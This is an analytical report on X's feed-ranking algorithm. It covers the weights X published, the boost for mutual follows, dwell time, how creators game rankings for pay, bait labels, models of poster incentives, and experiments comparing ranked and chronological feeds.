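| | Without the boost | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's photograph | 0.0318 | 0.1818 |
| Stranger's jibe | 0.0603 | 0.0603 |

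The stranger's jibe ranks first without the boost, but the friend's photograph scores three times as much as the jibe once the boost is applied. Much rage bait presumably comes from large accounts that do not follow their readers back, so the boost would lift many ordinary posts above rage bait.

The boost favours friends' posts whether they are friendly or hostile. If a friend had posted the jibe, its score would rise from 0.0804 to 0.6804, far ahead of the photograph. Facebook's closeness multiplier had the same weakness, since a quarrel between friends kept its full points. X may be counting on people being more polite to those who follow them back, which is plausible, but the boost doesn't measure politeness. It would also make little noticeable difference to someone who follows only journalists and celebrities and so has few mutual follows.

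Bier's figure is hard to assess because his statement leaves out how X identified rage bait, over what period it measured the fall, and whether it compared users with and without the boost. A fall is believable given the arithmetic, but a tenfold fall is much larger than researchers usually find when they change a ranking. It may depend on a narrow definition of rage bait, such as posts that drew a certain share of angry replies from strangers. Posters would also have had little time to adjust if X measured the fall within a few weeks of the change.

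His claim that X no longer favours replies goes further than the published weights support. X had changed which replies counted most, but on 13 August it still gave a predicted reply to a stranger's post ten times the weight of a like, and a predicted reply to a friend's post forty times.

### From replies to reading time

Users choose to reply, but they can add to dwell time, the time spent looking at a post before scrolling on, without making a decision. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula did not include a prediction of whether a user would dwell on a post, because people slow down for trashy content that they would never like or share.

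By August 2026 X had added dwell time to the formula, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second. This is by far the smallest positive weight in use, but it is multiplied by a number of seconds, which is usually much larger than the probability of a like or reply. If the model predicts that a user will spend ten seconds on a post, the post gains 10 × 0.004 = 0.04 points. An 8% chance of a like would add the same amount, and the photograph in the first example scored less than that in total. The comparison is rough because X may rescale the predicted seconds before applying the weight, but dwell time could already have determined the order of many posts in August.

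In October 2026 X moved its ranking further toward predicted reading time. This is an appealing way to curb rage bait, because an angry reply no longer has to be the main evidence that a post interested someone. A long, careful explanation can also rank well even if it leaves readers with nothing to add, whereas a formula built on replies would have ranked it low.

Time spent on a post is a poor guide to whether reading it was worthwhile. People can spend a minute reading a good explanation, scrolling through a fight, or trying to work out what a badly written post means. X could check the text of a reply for hostility, but silent reading gives it only a duration, so it would have to ask readers whether the time was well spent.

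## How accounts on X play to the published weights

Creators and marketers treat each release of X's code as a guide to getting more reach. They publish summaries and advice within hours, and far more people read those than open the code. Some of the advice has been wrong, and in early 2026 some of its numbers did not come from the new code.

### Advice from a release without weights

The code X published on 20 January 2026 named the actions its system predicted but left out the weights, which X said it excluded "for security reasons". Users still posted threads of advice. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes one, viewed more than 350,000 times, in which the poster wrote that X "will reward people who conversate". Other users recommended posting video or keeping to a single subject. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at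 Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

Other writers filled the gap with old weights. On the day of the release, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a reply had a weight of 13.5, or 75 if the post's author responded. Those were Twitter's 2023 weights. The Keyword reported an analysis by Charles Floate, a growth researcher, in which a two-way conversation counted for about 150 times as much as a like. The 2023 weights give a ratio of exactly 150 (75 ÷ 0.5), so his figure probably came from them too.

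In *The X Scoring System Explained*, the GitHub user tang-vu gave relative weights that X had not published. They were inconsistent, since one formula made a report about three times as heavy as a like and another made it about twenty times as heavy. tang-vu advised posters to attract replies by asking questions and creating debate, while avoiding anything that would make people block them. The real weights, which X published seven months later, broadly supported this strategy.

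### The claim that one report cancels 468 likes

X published its weights on 13 August 2026. The same day, Malk told creators in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that one angry person's report does more damage than 400 likes can repair. Others put the number at 468, the ratio between the weights for reports and likes. Both claims are wrong because the weights apply to predicted reports and likes, not to those a post has already received.

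X added an explanation to the code on 14 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). According to the explanation, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for an average post, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add (468 ÷ 1,000 = 0.47).

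The misreading could do harm, because anyone who believes that one report cancels hundreds of likes has a reason to organise reports against people they dislike. People misread positive weights in the same way. Copying a link has the largest positive weight, but it may add little to most scores if few viewers copy links. Social Media Today still repeated a Business Insider reporter's conclusion that the ranking is mainly focused on driving shares.

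Malk also warned that "posting more is now actively hurting you". The warning is based on a rule that lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, but X applies it only when several of those posts compete for places in the same viewer's feed. Someone who posts twelve times a day gets less from each extra post but doesn't necessarily lose reach overall.

Two weeks after the release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) turned it into advice for musicians. It recommended ending promotional posts with a question, such as which mix to release first, and getting fans from Discord or a mailing list to comment within 15 minutes. It also recommended keeping links to streaming services out of the main post, because X supposedly penalises them. The August weights show no such penalty and give a predicted click on an external link a small positive weight of 0.2, though a post that sends readers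 elsewhere might lose reading time. The advice about comments fits the weights better, but following it is a mild form of gaming, because comments that fans write on request are poor evidence that the post interested anyone.

### What X has paid posters for

Reach on X can also be worth money. The company began sharing revenue with posters in July 2023 and changed the rules several times in 2026:

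| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Creator Revenue Sharing begins |
| April 2026 | X tests moving part of the pay for copied posts to their original authors |
| July 2026 | X says it will expel accounts that solicit engagement three or more times |
| 8 September 2026 | Original Content Rewards replaces revenue sharing |

Descriptions of the old programme differ. OpenTweet (2026), which runs a website about using X, says the programme paid creators a share of the revenue from advertisements in the replies to their posts. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*, says it paid for impressions, the number of times X showed a post. The two may describe different stages of the programme. Either way, arguments helped creators' income, because a long quarrel has room for more advertisements and brings people back.

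Posters could also earn from other people's arguments. Akdogan (2026) writes in *X Original Content Rewards* that a sharp reply under a big account could pay more than a thoughtful post on the writer's own profile. This encouraged reply farming, or posting replies in bulk, often under popular accounts, to gain reach or pay. AI Social Media Simplified, a newsletter for creators, described a belief circulating in early 2026 that people had to reply hundreds of times a day to grow their accounts. It warned that those who filled their quota with "gm" (good morning) and emojis were using up their reach on empty replies.

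Most of this evidence comes from people who advise creators or sell them tools, so it shows that the practice was familiar but not how common it was. It is also unclear when replies stopped earning money. The newsletter said in January 2026 that they no longer did, while Akdogan and OpenTweet present this as part of the September change.

X first acted against copying. MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts* reports that in April Nikita Bier said X was testing tools to identify who first published a post and give them part of the revenue. By July X had extended the system to copied text and to copies with added watermarks or introductions. In *X updates its engagement bait detection*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle. In the same announcement, Bier explained the rule on soliciting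 engagement, with "I'll follow everyone who replies" as an example. He said X would remove repeat offenders from the programme and refer them for suspension, and that Grok had become better at finding them.

Under the September rules, X pays creators based on how many Premium subscribers see their original posts in the home timeline. Applicants need 500 verified followers and 500,000 verified home-timeline impressions in the previous 90 days. Views of replies do not count. X also excludes copied posts, automated content, "low-value reactions" and posts that solicit engagement, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *X Is Turning Creator Monetization Into an Originality Test*.

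These rules remove the direct reward for reply farming, but rage bait can still count as original content. Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026) quotes X's definition of original content as posts that reflect "your own voice, perspective, expertise, or creativity", and a newly written insult easily meets that definition. Replies also still earn posters money indirectly, because X pays for views in the home timeline and ranks a post higher there if it is likely to draw replies.

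### Rage bait for pay

Robby Lefkowitz, who posts as Murray Hill Guy, is the best-documented case. Roytburg reports that X had paid him a little under $80,000 by September 2026. That averages about $3,000 a month since he opened the account in June 2024. Lefkowitz said he typically made $3,000 to $10,000 a month, so most of the money probably came after the account took off in 2025.

He became known for a screenshot of a woman cancelling a date because the man wouldn't say whether he had voted for the New York politician Zohran Mamdani. The post drew more than 50 million views and, he said, about half the followers he had when interviewed. Afterwards he mostly posted about dating, often showing a woman's profile and asking followers to comment on her looks. He admitted inventing a story that he had illustrated with a real stranger's photo. He said he stood by about 80% of his posts and meant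 the rest to provoke. He said "Any engagement is good" about people who quoted his posts to attack him.

X never contacted him about breaking its rules, and it approved him for the new programme on the first day. Asking followers to judge a woman's appearance is a request for comments, but it isn't much like Bier's example of trading follows for replies, so a rule that catches those trades can easily miss this kind of provocation.

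One man's income can't show how many of X's paid posters relied on rage bait, and Roytburg found others who earned money with less controversy. X accepted that its payments had encouraged the wrong things, calling the old programme "misaligned". But according to Social Media Today, Musk cancelled an earlier plan to change the payments after some of his favourite users complained.

### Labels for bait and for spam replies

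Payment rules affect only posters in the programme, but in the autumn of 2026 X also began building defences into the ranking. On 19 November it added labels, at first switched off, for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. Grok assigns them regardless of account size. X describes the reply label's effect this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The share and click labels work the same way.

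In the earlier two-post example, predicted replies added 0.2000 to the score of the post mocking the user's city, bringing it to 0.0804. Without them, the post would score −0.1196, and X ranks posts with negative scores below all others. Under the August formula, no plausible number of extra likes would raise the score above zero.

The penalty applies only if Grok labels the post as bait, and the mocking post doesn't ask for a reply. Facebook's 2017 rule against engagement bait missed posts like this, and outsiders can't tell whether X's labels do too, because the company has not published the instructions it gives Grok. A separate label for insults keeps a post from being recommended to people who don't follow its author, but a joke about a city may not count as an insult. A sincere request for travel tips with the same predicted reactions would also lose 0.2000 points if Grok mislabeled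 it as bait.

X applies other labels to the replies themselves. These cover replies posted within seconds of a stranger's post ("fast reply spam"), machine-written replies ("llm slop") and gibberish, and each label lasts 30 days. X had been fighting machine-written spam for some time. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X spent 24 hours in July posting live updates on its campaign against chatbots.

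Reply speed is a crude test because people in a real conversation also answer quickly. On 24 November, X exempted users' replies to posts that mention them by name, and in early December it exempted their replies to anyone who had just replied to them. Larger accounts were already exempt. The changes protect ordinary conversations, but they probably also let two cooperating accounts reply to each other at any speed.

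X's public code gives the following picture for early December 2026:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Labels for very fast, machine-written or gibberish replies | On |
| Checking the top 200 candidate posts for bait labels | On |
| Removing reply, share or click points from labelled posts | Probably on, but the last switch is not public |
| 70% cut for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts or link clicks | Built, switched off |
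| Showing only one copy of the same image in a feed | Built, switched off |

Outsiders cannot inspect the live app, so "on" means only that X has published the measure as active. The main reason to think labelled posts do lose their points is that X would be unlikely to look up labels on 200 posts every time it builds a feed and then ignore them.

X calls the 70% cut a measure against "negativity". It would apply to posts with more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, presumably because people often repost things to criticise them. But they also repost earthquake warnings and reports of deaths without wanting to "like" them, so the measure could bury useful news.

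### Why mass reporting is less effective than it looks

Suppose a hundred people in a chat group agree to report a post. One shares the link, and the others open it and report the post. Antipov writes that, according to X's comments in the August code, negative feedback counts in ranking only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person who gave it. Reports from people who arrived through the link should therefore have little effect on the post's ranking.

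X also says that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If the hundred people had all seen the post in their home feeds, the model might learn that users like them tend to report such posts. X would then show the post less to other people like them, but the group was trying to cut off a different audience.

A determined group could get around the home-feed rule by following its target and waiting for posts to appear. The group's reports could still reach moderators. The evidence for the rule is X's description in August, which outsiders can't test without the data X uses to train the model.

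### Whether publishing the weights helps gaming

X withheld the weights in January, citing security, and the concern is reasonable. Posters who read the published weights learn that a copied link has a weight of 20, and some will ask readers to copy the link. X evidently expects this, because its code now checks for "copy link bait".

Posters could discover the basic incentive without the published weights. The January guides recommended questions and debate when X had published no current weights, and European parties had learned from their own Facebook statistics that attacks spread well. Marketers with many accounts can test what works, and former employees already know. Publishing the weights mainly gives that knowledge to people who have neither many accounts nor inside experience. Nobody appears to have measured whether gaming on X rose after the August release.

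When X withheld the weights, people passed off the 2023 weights as those for 2026. After August, anyone could check such claims against X's own file, along with X's claims about itself, including Bier's "15x boost" for friends' posts. These checks work only if the file stays current. By early December, the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Dividing the report weight by the like weight then gave about 330, so the figure of 468 was out of date as well as misunderstood.

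In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 2023 release, Narayanan argued that the risk of gaming does not in principle justify secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking harder to exploit. He added that this would be difficult for a company that had let go of so many engineers. In his view, platforms should disclose the signals they use and how they define engagement whether or not they publish any code.

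His argument works better for weights than for spam detection. A poster who knows the weight of a reply still has to write something that people will reply to, whereas a spammer who knows that the system flags replies sent within a certain number of seconds can just wait longer. X seems to make a similar distinction, since it published the weights but blanked out several of the cutoffs in its safety rules. Its new "Under the Hood" tool shows some users the labels that may have limited their reach. The tool falls between the two cases because it can help an honest user find a mistaken label but can also show a spammer which accounts X has caught.

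Researchers complain instead that the releases reveal too little. Thickstun called the January code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it to audit the platform. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms to test other ways of ranking, told Engadget that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the rest of the code does.

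The August release added the weights, the code X uses to train the model, and small versions of the model that outsiders can run on synthetic data. It did not include the trained model that ranks real feeds or the records of user behaviour behind it. Outsiders can therefore calculate how much a 4% chance of a reply adds to a post's score, but they can't tell which posts X expects to have that chance. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that critics have accused Musk of increasing his own reach and that of accounts close to his views. Researchers could find an explicit rule favouring such accounts by reading the code. A preference the model had learned from past user behaviour would not appear there, so they would have to look for it in the feeds X shows people.

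## Models of why posters adapt to a ranking rule

BuzzFeed's staff and several European political parties said Facebook's ranking pushed them towards divisive posts, and creators on X study its ranking weights to learn what will spread. Researchers have built simple models that show how little is needed to produce this pressure and how large a penalty is needed to reverse it. The models do not show that real posters behave this way, which researchers have tested separately with experiments and large collections of posts.

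### A poster with ten hours

Suppose a poster has ten hours a week to spend. An hour on quality brings 1 comment and gives users 1 unit of value, while an hour on provocation brings 3 comments and reduces value to users by 1 unit.

| Hours on quality | Hours on provocation | Comments | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | −10 |

If the platform ranks by comments, each hour a poster moves from quality to provocation adds two comments, so a poster who wants reach spends all ten hours on provocation. The platform gets three times as many comments, but users end up worse off than if the poster had published nothing.

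Suppose software detects a share d of the provocation, and the platform subtracts p points from the score for each hour's worth detected (a comment counts as one point). An hour of provocation then earns 3 − d × p points on average, while an hour of quality still earns 1. Quality earns more only if d × p is greater than 2.

Penalties are less effective at deterring provocation when the software misses some of it. X's bait labels cancel the points for predicted replies, which in this example would be a penalty of 3. That is enough only if the software catches more than two-thirds of the provocation. If it catches half, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is more than the provocation earned. The platform then has to penalize the poster in other ways, such as by demoting their other posts or withholding pay.

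If the software also wrongly flags a share f of quality work, an hour of quality work earns 1 − f × p, and quality earns more than provocation only when (d − f) × p > 2. If d is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 5. At a penalty of 6, provocation earns nothing and quality earns 0.4 an hour, so an honest poster's ten hours score 4 instead of 10. Once everyone has switched to quality, every post the software flags is a false detection, but the platform can't drop the penalty because provocation would again earn more than quality.

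If the detector is worse, with f at 0.2, no penalty works. A penalty of 5.5 leaves quality with −0.1 points an hour and provocation with 0.25, so only provocateurs have a reason to keep posting. A penalty above 6.7 makes quality the better choice, but both then score below zero. For any penalty to favour quality and still leave it worth posting, d has to be more than three times f, because provocation in this example draws three times as many comments as quality. Tricks that bring more engagement require a more accurate detector.

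### When readers can leave

The readers in this example keep commenting however bad the posts get. If they instead left any poster whose work had negative total value to them, the poster would do best to spend five hours on good work and five on provocation, the middle row of the table. The good work would keep readers from leaving over the provocation, and the total value to them would be exactly zero.

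*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) develops this idea into a full model of competing posters. Each poster publishes one item and chooses how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. A user then arrives, and the platform recommends the item with the highest predicted engagement among those the user would be willing to read. The poster of that item receives a payoff of 1, and the model subtracts every poster's effort from their payoff, whether or not the platform picks their item.

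In the version of the model based on Twitter, the formulas are:

- Value to the reader = quality − (tricks ÷ t) + α, where t is the reader's tolerance for tricks and α is what a post made with no effort is worth.
- Engagement = quality + tricks.
- Cost to the poster = quality + γ × tricks, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no poster could do better by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. Posters in this equilibrium vary their effort at random, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable effort.

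When all readers have the same tolerance and tricks take effort, posts with more tricks have at least as much quality as posts with fewer. For example, if t and α are both 1, a post with 3 units of tricks needs 2 units of quality to keep its reader. The model therefore predicts well-researched articles with lurid headlines, so quality alone doesn't show that a poster isn't gaming the ranking.

Surprisingly, making tricks harder in this model lowers the average quality of what people read. Suppose α is 0 and t is 1, so that each unit of tricks requires a unit of quality. Posters will never put in more than 1 unit of effort, since winning is worth only 1 to them. If tricks take no effort, posters can put the whole unit into quality. If a unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort, each pair takes 1.5, and posters can produce at most two-thirds of a unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude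 that platforms may raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because posters would no longer waste effort working them out.

This is an argument for publishing weights, as X did in August 2026, but readers may gain nothing from the extra quality. When tricks take no effort, posters add them until the post has zero value for the reader, however much quality it contains. The result also holds only while tricks are the easier way to gain engagement. If γ rose above 1, posters would stop using them. A weak deterrent can therefore make posts worse, even though a strong enough one would make them better.

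Ranking by engagement can also serve readers worse than picking posts at random. Under random picks, effort doesn't improve a poster's chances, so posters make none and readers get the basic value α. Under engagement ranking, competition among posters eliminates that value. When readers are all alike and α is positive, random picks are always better for them. When α is zero or negative, readers get nothing under either rule. With two kinds of reader, either rule can be better. In the researchers' constructed cases, engagement ranking did better when the two groups had fairly similar tolerance for tricks and worse when their tolerance differed widely.

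A company that cares only about engagement might also do better by ranking on quality. When readers differ widely in tolerance, a poster can realistically aim at only one group, so posters have less engagement to gain and put in less effort. In some of these cases, ranking on quality produces more total engagement. But a platform can't observe quality directly, so the researchers treat this rule as an ideal that surveys might approximate.

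The model's least realistic assumption is that readers can judge a post before they open it, since clickbait works because they can't. The model also assumes that the platform never recommends a post that would leave its reader worse off, but Twitter users told Milli and colleagues that some of the posts Twitter's ranking amplified made them feel worse. Real readers could therefore get less than zero benefit from the platform.

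The researchers' own test of the model is weak. They used Milli and colleagues' survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, treating an angry tone as the trick and the number of likes as quality. The two were slightly correlated, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may just mean that angry tweets attract likes. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues use a model of misinformation to argue similarly that engagement need not reveal what readers prefer, because it also depends on publishers' strategies.

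### A feedback loop with a fixed set of articles

Extreme posts can gain reach even if nobody changes what they write. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a list of ten news articles about one event, two from each of five political positions ranging from far left to far right. Readers arrive one at a time, click on an article and may then like or share it. Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus. The model then re-sorts the list by popularity for the next reader. With full personalisation, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each get a list based only on their own group's clicks.

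The researchers first measured how 432 Americans responded to lists of articles in random order. An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked than the one just below it, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of those with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

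With a bonus of 100, this last difference matters a lot. A hundred clicks from far-left readers, half of them followed by a like or share, add 5,100 popularity points, while a hundred from moderates, 35% of them followed by a like or share, add 3,600. The articles that the far left prefers therefore move up the list, where moderates are more likely to click on them too.

In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with each reader's choices. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone, while the others combined full personalisation with the bonus of 100. On the personalised lists, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist readers showed no significant change. For right-leaning readers, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

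The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, so it can't separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect. The bonus was also very large, and participants had to click on something, unlike users of a real feed. The set of articles never changed, but a publisher who saw far-right stories rise like this would have an obvious reason to write more of them.

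### Do real posters learn from rewards?

The best-known evidence comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), which used software to find moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about a quarter of a tweet more. The effect could compound, but probably not indefinitely, because it was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer.

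It was also weaker among users with politically extreme contacts. These users expressed more outrage to begin with, and the researchers suggest they relied less on likes because they had learned from their feeds what was normal.

These are correlations, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter. In the first, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more often as they went on. After scrolling through a feed that was three-quarters outrage, their first choice favored the outraged tweet by about five to one. But participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn what a network rewards but doesn't measure how much they care about those rewards without being asked to.

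Later studies of hostile posts give mixed results. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted less hate in the same person's next post but more hate the following week. One possible reason is that people often post again before they have seen most of their upvotes. Even so, a pattern that reverses with the time window is weak support for a simple theory of reward. According to Markowitz and Taylor, a study of the similar network Gab found no link between likes on hateful posts and later toxicity, while a study of X found that likes preceded more hate. They also describe an analysis of 1.2 million tweets by American politicians, which found that uncivil tweets drew more likes and that the politicians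 then became more uncivil.

A much larger experiment tested the effect of engagement directly. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) used data on 4.9 million Twitter users. Twitter had randomly chosen some of their tweets to show more often for two weeks. Each extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend only 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, though the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more. Users also wrote more tweets, but a count of tweets can't show whether the content changed. Srinivasan (2023) likewise found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after a post went viral.

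Most posters hardly respond to the ranking and a few respond a lot, so a model in which every poster responds fully doesn't fit. Those few probably include page farms and paid creators, whose income depends on reach and who publish far more than most people.

Rewards can also encourage better posts. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review their experiments with a simulated Facebook. Participants rewarded for sharing interesting posts shared more falsehoods, while those rewarded for accuracy shared more accurate posts, even dull ones. Adding a "trust" button beside the like button had a similar effect to rewarding accuracy. But people who had learned to share misinformation kept sharing more of it than others after the rewards stopped, so changing the signals may not undo old habits quickly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, where nobody was trying to game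 the trust button.

### Changing the supply without changing minds

Most experiments on feeds test whether a ranking changes readers' views. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (November 2026) argues that these experiments miss a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, and posters learn what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. He calls this a "selection environment" and argues that it can do serious damage even if experiments find little short-term persuasion.

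The logic is sound. Comparing users on two rankings can't reveal a change in the pool of posts that both rankings draw on.

The mix of posts can shift even if no poster changes style. Suppose two people each write ten posts a week, and all of one person's posts are provocative while none of the other's are. If the provocative poster goes viral and then doubles their output, as Srinivasan's results suggest they might, the provocative share rises from half to two-thirds. Posters who get no response may also stop posting. This makes Clementson's argument more plausible, because the evidence that rewarded people post more is stronger than the evidence that they post differently.

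Nobody has yet shown how much a ranking rule changes what people post. The most direct test would randomise posters instead of viewers. A platform could score some posters' work under a different rule for several months, tell those posters about the change, and have people who don't know which rule applied rate the posts. The two groups of posters would still compete for the same places in feeds, so the test might misstate the effect of a full launch. The platform could avoid this problem by introducing the new rule in some countries months before others and comparing what people write in the two groups of countries.

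Outsiders could run a cheaper test on X, whose public code now shows roughly when some of its weights change. They could collect posts from a fixed list of accounts, including those that soon stop posting, and from a sample of new accounts. They would then compare what people wrote before and after each change, ignoring how far each post spread. Posts by the same people on a platform that had not changed its ranking would help rule out the effect of the news. If the supply argument is right, rage bait should become less common after X reduces the reward for it, first among people who earn money from their reach, and even chronological feeds should become calmer. If posters keep writing the same things and only the order of their posts changes, the argument is wrong, at least over that period.

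## Switching the ranking off

The most direct way to stop rewarding provocation is to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, so a post with a furious comment thread is placed no higher than one that nobody answers. Researchers randomly assigned people to such feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023. Both experiments measured how removing the ranking affects readers but, like other small tests, they can't show how posters would respond.

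### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta ran the first large test during the 2020 US election campaign. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From late September to late December, a random group on each platform had a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranking.

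People on the chronological feed used the platforms less. The volunteers were already heavy users, and those who kept Facebook's ranking spent 73% more time on it each day than the average American user. Those on the chronological feed spent 37% more than the average user, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group spent (137 compared with 173, if the average user is 100). On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, a drop of about a ninth. Some of the time taken from Instagram went to TikTok and YouTube.

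What people saw also changed, partly for the worse. Guess and colleagues found that political content and content from untrustworthy sources increased on both platforms. On Facebook, political content rose by about 15% and untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by nearly half. Facebook users also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

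This mixture makes sense if a ranking system does several things at once. Facebook's formula favoured posts that started arguments, but it also penalised clickbait and low-quality news. A chronological feed removes both the boost and the penalties. A platform that wanted less incivility without more misinformation would have to keep the penalties, so its feed would not be purely chronological.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, or political knowledge.

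### Removing reshares

A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), kept Facebook's ranking but removed every reshared post. It also lasted three months and had about 23,000 participants. Facebook's own researchers trusted reshares less than any other part of the feed.

Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about recent news. Reshares had been carrying accurate reports as well as hoaxes, and participants did not make up the difference elsewhere. Polarisation and other political attitudes again showed no significant change. The same was true of a third experiment in the collaboration, which reduced content from politically like-minded sources, according to the summary in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

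So three large changes to people's feeds had no measurable effect on their views. This is good evidence that three months of a different feed, late in a presidential campaign, does little to change the views of adults who have used Facebook for years. It is weaker evidence about how those earlier years of use had affected their views.

### Emergency measures during the study

Around the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, partly by giving more weight to its ratings of publishers' quality, so the ranked feed in these experiments was not its normal one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi, Filippo Menczer and colleagues argued that these measures reduced misinformation in the control group, the people who kept the ranked feed. Readers of the 2023 paper could therefore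 wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had already warned that another version of the algorithm might have given different results. Facebook had also publicly announced several of the measures in 2020. But their warning was too general to show which way the result was likely to be off, even though the direction was fairly clear. If the study had used the ordinary ranking as the comparison, the increase in untrustworthy content would probably have been smaller and might have disappeared.

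The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less. People on the chronological feed saw far more untrustworthy content than the control group, yet the two groups' attitudes did not diverge. However, because of the emergency measures, nobody in the study used the ordinary ranking throughout, so the results cannot establish that the ordinary ranking had no effect on attitudes.

### X in 2023

The study of X did not need the company's cooperation, because X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

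Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. Among people used to the chronological feed, some switched the ranking on. Among people used to the ranked feed, some switched it off. The table compares each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there, in standard deviations:

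| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people in comparison) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people in comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
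| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching to the ranked feed had modest but not trivial effects. About 25% of those who switched considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These shifts in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

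Switching the ranking off did not undo the effects of switching it on, and Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow as the reason. The ranked feed showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who then turned the ranking off would still be following the accounts they had added.

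This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found nothing, since it only switched the ranking off. The explanation is plausible but not established. People who had chosen X's chronological feed before the study were older, better educated and keener on news, and they may also have differed in ways the survey did not capture, such as how open they were to new accounts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on measured characteristics, but reweighting can't rule out the effect of unmeasured ones. The second experiment is very unlikely to have been too small to detect an effect of the same size, since it had three times as many people as the first.

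The two feeds were quite different to read:

| Share of posts | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
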